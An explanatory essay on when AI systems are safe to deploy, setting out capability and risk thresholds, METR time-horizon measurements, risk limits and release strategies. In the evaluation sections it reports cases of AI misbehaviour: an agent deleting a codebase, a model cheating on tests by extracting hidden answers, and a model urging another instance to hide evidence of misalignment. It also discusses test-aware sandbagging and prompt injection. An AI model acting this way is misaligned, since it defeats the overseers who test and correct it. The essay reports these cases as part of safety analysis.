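# Capability, unsafe capability and safe capability thresholds in the timing of AI deployment

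## Three thresholds and what it means to deploy a system

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide when a system is ready for real use. This depends partly on whether the system does its task well enough to be worth having and partly on whether people can use it at an acceptable risk. A system may meet one of these conditions well before the other. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts of evidence that appeared before December 2025, AI systems could diagnose more accurately than physicians in certain simulated settings but still lacked the reliability and consistency that clinics need. A hospital deciding when to adopt such a system has to weigh the harm its mistakes could do to patients against any benefit they would miss by waiting.

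The *capability threshold* for a task is the point at which a system does the task well enough to be worth using, leaving risk aside. The *safe capability threshold* is the point at which the system, together with its safeguards, does the task usefully and within a risk limit. *Safeguards* are measures that lower a system's risk, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, human review, limits on access and security against theft. The *risk limit* is the highest probability and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept from the deployment. People set it in different ways, sometimes by comparison with how well humans do the same job. A system has *unsafe capability* when it has crossed its capability threshold but using it still carries more risk than the limit allows. The *unsafe interval* is the time, or the range of capability, between the two thresholds. When there is such an interval,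 the unsafe capability threshold is the same point as the capability threshold.

The three thresholds are an analytic device rather than any one author's theory, but published work draws some similar distinctions. In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk of May 2023, Garfinkel proposed shrinking the gap between the point where a risk of catastrophe appears in the world and the point where society has "sufficient protections" against it, including laws and shutdown procedures. Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk described this gap as a time lag. The gap does not depend on whether a system is worth using for a particular task. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on how fast AI can spread through the economy, describes a "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful AI agents (systems that act on a computer or elsewhere with little supervision). The essay treats unreliability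 mainly as a limit on usefulness, so its distinction has two parts rather than three.

### The definitions in symbols

Let x stand for how capable the system is at the task. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Accordingly, x measures skill at one task in one setting, not general intelligence. V(x) is the value of the system's work at level x, in hours saved or any other unit, excluding any harm. The lowest value at which anyone would bother to use the system is v*. Let m be a set of safeguards, and r(x, m) the risk that remains when a system at level x runs with them. Risk combines probability and severity, so to get a single number one can fix the severity (for example, a dose that injures a patient) and let r be how often harm of that kind occurs. The risk limit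 is r*.

Safeguards also cost something. Call the value they take away c(m), which is zero or more. It forms part of what people in the field call the safety tax, the extra cost, lost performance or delay that someone accepts in order to make a system safe. The definitions then read:

- The system is capable at level x if V(x) ≥ v*.
- The system is safely capable at level x if, for some available m, both V(x) − c(m) ≥ v* and r(x, m) ≤ r*.

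A system cannot be safely capable of a task before it is capable of it. Since c(m) is never negative, any system that satisfies V(x) − c(m) ≥ v* also satisfies V(x) ≥ v*, so the lowest safely capable level cannot be below the lowest capable one. This argument uses no facts about AI, so evidence is needed to determine whether the unsafe interval for a given task has zero length, lasts ten years, or never ends.

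An addition that makes the system more useful, such as a better drug database, counts as a gain in x, while m covers only what people add to reduce risk. The phrase "the point from which" implies that a system, once safely capable, stays so as it improves. V(x) probably does rise with x, more or less by definition, but r(x, m) need not fall. If risk rises again at higher levels of capability, a system can leave the safe region by improving, and each level then has to be checked separately against both conditions.

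### An invented case: ordering drug doses

Suppose a hospital writes 2,000 drug orders a day and a developer offers it a system that reads the patient's record and orders the dose. A usable system would save a doctor two minutes per order. The hospital will accept at most one harmful error in 10,000 orders. These figures are invented.

Version A gets one order in five wrong, and a tenth of its wrong orders would do harm. Correcting its orders takes doctors longer than writing their own, so it falls short of v* and its risk hardly matters. Version B is right often enough that doctors are glad to have it, but it makes one harmful error in 500 orders, which is twenty times the limit. Version C makes one harmful error in 20,000 orders, which is half the limit.

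If version B is unchanged but a pharmacist checks each order before it goes out and catches a share q of the harmful errors, the rate that reaches patients is (1 − q)/500. To bring this down to one in 10,000, the pharmacist has to catch at least 95 percent of the harmful errors.

| Arrangement | Harmful errors that reach patients | At 2,000 orders a day | Worth using? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
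| Version A alone | 1 in 50 | 40 a day | No | No |
| Version B alone | 1 in 500 | 4 a day | Yes | No |
| Version C alone | 1 in 20,000 | 1 every 10 days | Yes | Yes |
| Version B, pharmacist catches 98% | 1 in 25,000 | 1 every 12 or 13 days | Yes | Yes |
| Version B, pharmacist catches 80% | 1 in 2,500 | 4 every 5 days | Yes | No |

With an attentive pharmacist, version B is slightly safer than version C on its own. If the developer needs another two years to build version C, a hospital without spare pharmacists faces a two-year unsafe interval, while a hospital with them faces none, even though both have the same model on the same day. Safe capability is therefore a property of the whole arrangement, not just the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between a model and a system: GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models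 with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other parts. Safe capability also depends on the people who work with the system.

However, the pharmacist's checking also takes time. At half a minute per order, it takes about 17 hours of staff time a day, while the doctors save some 67 hours, so the arrangement is still worthwhile. If a proper check means recalculating the dose from scratch, and that takes two minutes, the checking uses up all the time saved. The arrangement would then meet the risk limit but not be worth running. The hospital also can't take the 98 percent for granted, because only four orders in 2,000 are harmful, and people who see a machine get things right all day tend to stop looking closely, a tendency known as automation bias. The last row of the table may well be the realistic one.

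The setting matters as much as the staff. A version C whose error rate was measured on adult wards might do far worse with children, whose doses depend heavily on weight. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research about loss of control over AI systems, recommend looking beyond the model to the deployment context, the affordances (what the environment enables the system to do) and the permissions (what it has authority to do). These factors also apply in the hospital. At the same level of x, a system that is allowed to draft an order but not release it poses a smaller risk than one with authority over the dispensing cabinet.

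### Where the definitions come under strain

A chess program is the easiest case. At some level of skill it becomes worth playing against, and the worst it can do at that level is lose. The risk condition holds for every x, so it never delays deployment, and there is no unsafe interval. The same would be true of many modest tasks. But even for chess this depends on the physical setup, since a program that moves the pieces with a powerful robotic arm could injure a child playing against it.

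Misuse poses a harder problem than malfunction. All the errors in the hospital example are malfunctions, meaning that the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Another malfunction occurred in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this incident as an early case of agents taking irreversible actions that their users did not anticipate. In misuse (or malicious use), the user intends harm and the system does what the user wants. If somebody with a stolen hospital login asks for a lethal dose, version C will carry out the request more dependably than version B.

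As x rises, the risk from malfunction tends to fall, because being good at a task includes not botching it. The risk from misuse tends to rise, because a more capable system is more useful to everyone, including those who would misuse it. But such a system may also be better at recognising a poisoner's request and refusing it. Where misuse dominates, waiting for the next version does not by itself end the unsafe interval, and the developer has to change m, perhaps by setting a hard ceiling on doses or checking more strictly who is asking. Refusals alone are an unreliable safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

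Some cases do not fit neatly into either misuse or malfunction. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, and the agent then acts against its own user. The user has suffered a malfunction, but a person intended the harm. Misalignment, in which an AI system uses its capabilities in ways that people do not want, is also hard to classify. Stix and colleagues treat it as one kind of malfunction, alongside "pure malfunctions" that have nothing to do with misalignment. That seems right, since no user intends the result. But it means that not all malfunctions can be assumed to become rarer as a system becomes more skilled, because a more skilled misaligned system may pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

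For some tasks, success is itself the harm, as in designing a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. No safeguard can remove the damage and leave the value, because anything that prevents the damage also prevents the task from succeeding. A system can have a capability threshold for such a task, but no safe capability threshold exists, so the unsafe interval never closes. It seems better to let V measure value to whoever wants the task done. If V instead treated such work as having no value, V(x) would never reach v* and the system would never count as capable, which would hide the fact people most need to know about it, that it can do the task.

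In these cases, whether a task has a safe capability threshold depends a good deal on how the task is described. A request to break into a company's network may involve the same keystrokes whether it comes from a thief or from a penetration tester, an expert whom the company has hired to attack its network so that it can repair the weak points. Breaking into networks for anyone who asks has no safe capability threshold that most people would recognise, but testing them for owners who have proved that the network is theirs may have one, almost entirely because access is limited.

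### Unsafe work and dangerous ability

Doing a task unsafely is different from having the ability to do great harm. With version B, four patients a day receive a harmful dose, but there is no reason to fear that it will help build a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives a clearer example: a future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control because it can do nothing except drive. An earlier model that ran into pedestrians would be just as incapable of escaping human control.

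An example of the opposite combination is a general-purpose assistant that answers biology questions almost without error. It does its task well and safely for nearly everybody, but a rare user could use the answers to cause harm. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models were capable enough to help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

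Company policies mostly address the second complaint. They set *danger thresholds*, levels of ability to cause serious harm that trigger required safeguards. This follows the pattern Karnofsky (2024) called an if-then commitment, in which mitigations Y must be in place if a model has capability X. Companies usually call such a level a "capability threshold", which can be confused with the term defined above for the point at which a system becomes useful.

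The difference shows in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on inability, in which the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Such an argument about catastrophic harm could succeed completely for version B, and the hospital would still be right to refuse that version.

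The two complaints are therefore clearly separate for narrow systems, but probably not for very general ones. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would likely also have some dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit. If the task is as broad as "do a research assistant's work", crossing the capability threshold could also take a system past a danger threshold. Its developers could then no longer argue that it is safe because it is unable to cause harm, even though it had only just become useful.

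Capability alone does not cause harm. Garfinkel's slides describe unsafe AI as the result of dangerous capabilities plus misalignment, and he adds that intentional misuse could lead to catastrophe without misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. In misuse, the propensity comes from the user, so the developer can act only on the capabilities and the environment.

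### Degrees of deployment

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and it comes in degrees. A developer can use the system internally, offer it to selected customers, open it to the public through a website or a programming interface (API), or publish its weights (the numbers that determine how the model works) so that anyone can download and run it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

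As access widens along this gradient, the developer controls fewer safeguards. With hosted access, users can do little more than type an input and read an output, and the developer can revoke access if it is gated. An API lets users do more, sometimes including training the model further, but the developer can still track activity and limit its rate. Once people can download the model, misuse becomes hard to trace and users can more easily remove controls such as content filters. The developer also cannot recall open weights after finding a fault. But wider access lets outside researchers study the system properly and keeps power over it from concentrating in a few large companies. Solaiman treats the choice of access level as a tension between these benefits and the control of risk.

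The degree of deployment determines which m are available. A system therefore has a separate safe capability threshold for each degree, and we can't say whether it is safe to deploy without specifying how widely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (MAIAM, 2026) develops a similar idea using two boundaries. The capability boundary is the most capability and autonomy that anyone should build or deploy. For each capability level below that maximum, the accessibility boundary sets how broad access should be and under what conditions, with access narrowing as capability increases.

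Developers can also release a system in stages and look for problems between stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. This approach requires the developer to keep control of the unreleased weights. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 by first offering a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

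Internal use is the most cautious degree of deployment when the concern is misuse by strangers, but it may not be when the concern is malfunction. A developer can give a system permissions inside the company that no customer would get, such as authority to change the company's own code, and outsiders can see little of how companies use their systems internally. A version that meets the risk limit when customers only chat with it could exceed the same limit when it runs as an agent on the developer's own servers.

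## Measuring what a system can do and what it can do safely

Applying the two conditions in the definitions requires quantifying them, and evaluators have far more practice measuring skill than harm.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours.

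METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software scores the runs, and people review any that look suspicious. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% success.

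On this curve, the odds of success at a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance of success, odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%, and odds of 99 to 1 mean 99%.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours, because METR's human testers had little background on each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear success criteria. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

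The 50 percent figure is an average across tasks, though it is easy to misread as the chance of success on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could use GPT-5 with some confidence on the tasks it always gets right if it could identify them in advance, but otherwise it would have to check everything.

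### How far the answer depends on the reliability demanded

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so requiring the higher success rate shortens the task by a factor of at least five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. It does seem more useful than the 50% figure, but one failure in five is still far too many for most work that nobody checks.

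We can extend the same curve to 99% if we treat 16 hours (960 minutes) as exact. The 80% horizon is 186 minutes, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (960/186)^b = 4 and b is about 0.845. For odds of 99 to 1, h/t has to be 99^(1/0.845), or about 230. The 99% horizon is therefore 960/230, or roughly 4 minutes.

The table below repeats the calculation for other success rates. It has a second column because Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours.

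| Success rate demanded | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3 h 6 min | Task length if the 80% horizon is 4 h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds | 58 seconds |

The rows above 80 percent are extrapolated from the data, so they aren't measurements of Claude Mythos Preview. They only illustrate how much the length of task a model can do depends on the reliability required. If a model can do two days' work at one level of reliability but only four minutes' work at a higher one, it has no single level of ability that a developer could compare with a threshold.

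The 99% figure is also fragile because it depends on the 50% horizon, and METR's 16-hour estimate of that horizon is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall to about 50 seconds. A better result on long tasks would make the model look worse on short ones, without any new evidence about short tasks.

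METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that an accurate one would need many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that the result would depend heavily on methodological choices and on any broken tasks. If one task in a hundred had a fault that made it impossible to pass, an agent that did everything else perfectly would only just reach 99 percent. (How many trials it takes to show a low failure rate is a question for the next section.)

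*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 4-minute estimate falls within this flat range, so a small change in the success rate could change the estimated horizon a lot.

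METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50 and 80 percent. If so, we can roughly estimate the delay between an agent that manages a task half the time and one that manages it 99 times in 100. A horizon must double nearly eight times to grow from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot, which would make the delay a little over two and a half years. At seven months per doubling, the average since 2019 in METR's original paper, it would be more than four and a half years. This is an estimate of a delay in reliability, and it depends on all the assumptions above, but it suggests that an unsafe interval could be long even while capability grows quickly.

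### Longer tasks and real work

The 16-hour figure was already at the limit of what METR could measure. Its current test suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) reported in March that as models exhausted the suite, the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

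That November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

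Companies have also begun to publish their agents' success rates on in-house work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for inference and serving (running trained models for users). OpenAI made these estimates itself and describes them as a partial picture.

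Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. Some of this gap depends on who is timed, since an expert in a field may finish a task in a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but Naam still finds a large discrepancy after allowing for that. His conclusion seems too strong if it means that METR measured the wrong thing, because METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. But it does give developers a good reason not to assume they can hand an AI jobs as long as its benchmark horizon.

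### From failures to harm

Suppose somebody measured a 99% horizon properly, on real work. A developer still couldn't tell from it whether the system was safe, because the failure rate is only one factor in expected harm:

expected harm from failures = failure rate × share of failures that do harm × severity of the harm

A system that fails less often can still be more dangerous. For example, a hypothetical agent that drafts replies to letters might fail one time in ten, with only one failed draft in 1,000 hurting anybody. Another agent that manages a company's backups might fail one time in 100, with half of its failures destroying data. The letter-writing agent does harm once in 10,000 tasks and the backup agent once in 200, so if the harms are equally severe, the backup agent is fifty times as dangerous.

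The formula also leaves out runs that succeed. An agent may write a program that does exactly what its user wanted and passes every test, but also lets an intruder in. Or the user may have wanted something harmful. To include these cases, we must add the success rate times the share of successes that do harm, times severity. At 99 percent reliability, there are 99 successes for every failure. If one failure in ten does harm, one harmful success in 990 doubles the total, assuming equal severity. As a system becomes more reliable, more of its remaining risk may lie in runs that a capability test would count as passes.

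Safeguards can target any of these factors. In the hospital example, the pharmacist lowered the share of failures that do harm but did not lower the failure rate.

### Comparing risk and reward across jobs

The share of failures that do harm, and how severe the harm is, differ greatly from job to job. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues tried to compare both for work that human experts do with the help of large language models (LLMs). By "doubly jagged" they mean that LLMs do well at some tasks and badly at similar ones, and that the risk of using them also varies from task to task, in a different pattern.

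Chawla and colleagues began with 609 tasks in 27 computer occupations, taken from O*NET, a standard database of what people do at work. Six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated each task from 0 to 5 for reward and for risk. Reward is the time or cost that an expert would save by using an LLM, at the same quality of work and after subtracting the effort of finding and fixing its errors. Risk is the increase in the likelihood and severity of harm compared with an expert working alone. The researchers averaged the six models' ratings and weighted the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency to get a score for each occupation. Their measure of risk-aware productivity is reward minus risk.

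The two ratings roughly match the two conditions in the definitions. The reward rating approximates V(x) − c(m), where the safeguard m is the expert's checking, and the risk rating is a proxy for r(x, m).

Reward exceeded risk in 22 of the 27 computing occupations. Web developers scored 3.94 for reward and 2.55 for risk, while information security engineers scored 3.46 for reward and 4.16 for risk. The two jobs differ much more in risk than in reward. Of the 74 tasks with high risk, only one also had a high reward.

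Chawla and colleagues got a very different result when they extended the analysis to healthcare and law, where risk exceeded reward in 99 of 108 roles. The nine exceptions were mostly administrative or supporting jobs, such as paralegals, medical transcriptionists and pharmacy aides. Pharmacists scored 2.79 for reward and 4.33 for risk.

The figure of 99 out of 108 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the scores are LLMs' opinions and nobody observed any harm or saved time. Six human experts reviewed 90 of the tasks and agreed with 97 percent of the reward scores and 93 percent of the risk scores. But they first saw the models' scores and a summary of the models' reasons, which probably pushed them towards agreement, and they reviewed only computing tasks. The prompt also included a worked example that gave pharmacists a risk of 5 and a reward of 3. If Chawla and colleagues used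 the same prompt for healthcare, the pharmacists' score partly repeats what the models had been told.

Subtracting risk from reward is also problematic, because a point on one scale may not be worth a point on the other. Surgical assistants scored 3.80 for risk but only 0.95 for reward, presumably because an LLM can't do the physical work. About 30 of the 99 roles had reward scores of 2 or less. In many of those jobs an LLM may not have reached the capability threshold, so they are poor examples of unsafe capability. Conversely, a role in which reward exceeds risk could still be over an organisation's risk limit. The study is better evidence that risk and usefulness vary separately than that LLMs are too dangerous for any particular job.

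### When an illegitimate success counts

Even when software scores a test automatically, it can be unclear what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported finding more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

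METR estimated the 50% horizon in three ways. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. It was 71 hours when METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. It was over 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

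The same model therefore has three horizons, and the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. Which one to use depends on the question. An answer that merely gets past the checker is of little use to somebody who wants a working program, so 11.3 hours is the more sensible figure for usefulness. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if there had been no shortcut. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate of cheating. The cheating is relevant to risk, because an agent that ignores the rules of a test to get a better score may ignore the limits its employer has set. None of the three horizons measures how often it would.

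A test could measure that more directly by running the agent in a simulation and counting how often it takes serious action against targets outside its assignment without being asked. If the testers switch off some safeguards for the test, the count is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour.

Such counts can also be hard to compare between models. Suppose a newer model completes actions of this kind in twice as many runs as an older one. The newer model may try to go beyond its assignment more often, or it may try about as often and succeed more. The distinction hardly matters when estimating how much damage an unfiltered system could do, but it matters a great deal to a developer choosing between training the model to behave differently and restricting what it can access.

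### What tests miss

A capability test measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. People in the field call this elicitation. Failing a task doesn't show that the model can't do it, because poor elicitation can miss abilities that someone with better tools or more patience may find later.

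Time limits make evaluations more likely to underestimate a model. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and evaluated it on five tasks. According to its summary, METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A model's users, including any who mean harm, have months to explore it. The consequences of underestimating a model depend on the threshold. A developer that underestimates how useful a model is loses some revenue or releases the model later than it might have, while one that underestimates how well the model could help with an attack may release it without safeguards that its own policy would have required.

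Better elicitation does not help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Such a model could behave well only while somebody is checking, or deliberately do badly at a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

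METR nevertheless found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer such tendencies. That model might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and the test results could look the same in both cases. METR writes that a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

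## How safe is safe enough

The safe capability threshold depends partly on the risk limit, r*, which people have to choose, so a developer could measure harm perfectly and still not know when to deploy. If a system's risk halves every year, a limit ten times as strict adds about 3.3 years to the unsafe interval, because it takes about 3.3 halvings to divide a risk by ten.

Risk limits in existing industries can differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that authorities accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A system whose risk halves every year would meet the looser limit almost 17 years before the stricter one.

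### Absolute limits

The most direct approach is to set a numerical limit on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require operators to keep any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

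An absolute limit can also be stricter for large accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times less likely.

An absolute limit is attractive mainly because people can set it before they see a system's results. Afterwards, a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk to compare with it, which is hard for advanced AI because there are few past incidents to learn from and little understanding of why systems fail. Koessler and colleagues also warn that an absolute limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, so motivated reasoning may distort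 the estimate instead of the limit.

### Parity with a human

For a job that people already do, their safety record can serve as the limit on how much harm a machine may cause. If a machine replaces a driver and causes no more harm than the driver would have, people are no worse off on average, and nobody has to decide from scratch how many deaths are acceptable. Where accident records exist, as they do for driving, the limit comes from that data.

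It matters a lot which human driver sets the standard. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the United States. If sober drivers cover nearly all the miles, their rate of fatal crashes is roughly 60 percent of the average. A car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver would then be about one and a half times as dangerous as a sober driver.

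Matching human drivers' safety per mile also doesn't keep total harm constant. If driverless cars took over all travel and were so convenient that people traveled 20 percent more, cars that caused 10 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would still kill 8 percent more people. Some AI systems do things that no human does, such as answering millions of strangers' questions about biology in a day, so there is no human safety record to match.

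### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Under a marginal-risk rule, a developer may release a system if it adds little to the risk from what is already available. If anyone can find the recipe for a poison in a library, withholding a chatbot that repeats it protects hardly anybody. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this kind of limit where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

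A rule that limits how much risk each release may add can still let the total risk grow, because the baseline can include systems that other developers have already released. Let b be the yearly probability of some catastrophe given everything now available, and let δ be the increase that the rule allows. The first developer may release a system that raises the probability to b + δ. That system then becomes part of the baseline, so the next developer may raise the probability to b + 2δ. After n releases it can reach b + nδ without anyone breaking the rule. If b and δ are both 1 in 10,000, ten releases can raise the yearly risk to 11 in 10,000.

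A single careless developer can have the same effect. Suppose three developers have kept the risk at 2 in 10,000, and a fourth, which follows no rule, releases a system that raises it to 20 in 10,000. The three can now release systems about as dangerous as the fourth's, on the grounds that these add little risk. Their limit has risen tenfold because of a decision they had no part in. If companies also count systems they expect from competitors, the limit would rise before anybody had released anything, and Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

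Regulators could stop the drift by freezing the baseline at a particular date, or at the risk without any AI. But the rule then becomes an absolute limit on total risk, and it may require a developer to withhold a system whose release would change very little. A marginal rule is reasonable for a single decision but works poorly when a whole industry follows it. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, make the related point that discussions of risk management often look at one company's processes, while society accepts the risk from all the companies together.

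### Weighing risk against benefit

An absolute limit takes no account of what people lose when a developer holds a system back. Imagine that the hospital's doctors, working alone, made six harmful errors a day. Rejecting version B of the dosing system because it makes four would then cost two patients a day. Weighing risks against benefits is the only one of the four approaches that counts all such losses. (One can also derive a limit from the cost of delay, as a later section does.)

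Shipping offers some precedent. Maritime regulators used data from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much benefit must accompany each expected death. They estimated the benefit from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count in principle, but find them even harder to measure than risks. It is hard to predict how likely a particular model is to help cure a cancer, and harder still to compare that with the expected deaths from a terrorist attack. They suggest that standards should focus on harm until the measurements improve. Better measurement would not solve the problem of fairness, since the people who gain from a system may not be the people it puts at risk.

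### Which threshold to use, and who should set it

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first define its risk limit, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then identify the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit unless the company added safeguards. The company would rely mainly on this danger threshold from day to day, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause. They don't recommend basing decisions simply on whether a risk estimate exceeds the limit, because such estimates are so unreliable.

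A risk limit gives the danger threshold a justification it would otherwise lack. Without a risk limit, a company could unknowingly set its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at very different levels of risk. But the thresholds are only as reliable as the company's understanding of how capabilities could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not settle them.

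They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit, since the public bears much of the risk. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts this question in autumn 2024, along with many others about several kinds of thresholds. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

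| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts seem to distrust companies because of their incentives. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). They were much less sure how to choose the limit. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, while the risks people accept in everyday life scored almost exactly zero. A strict rule against deploying a system over the limit also scored almost exactly zero.

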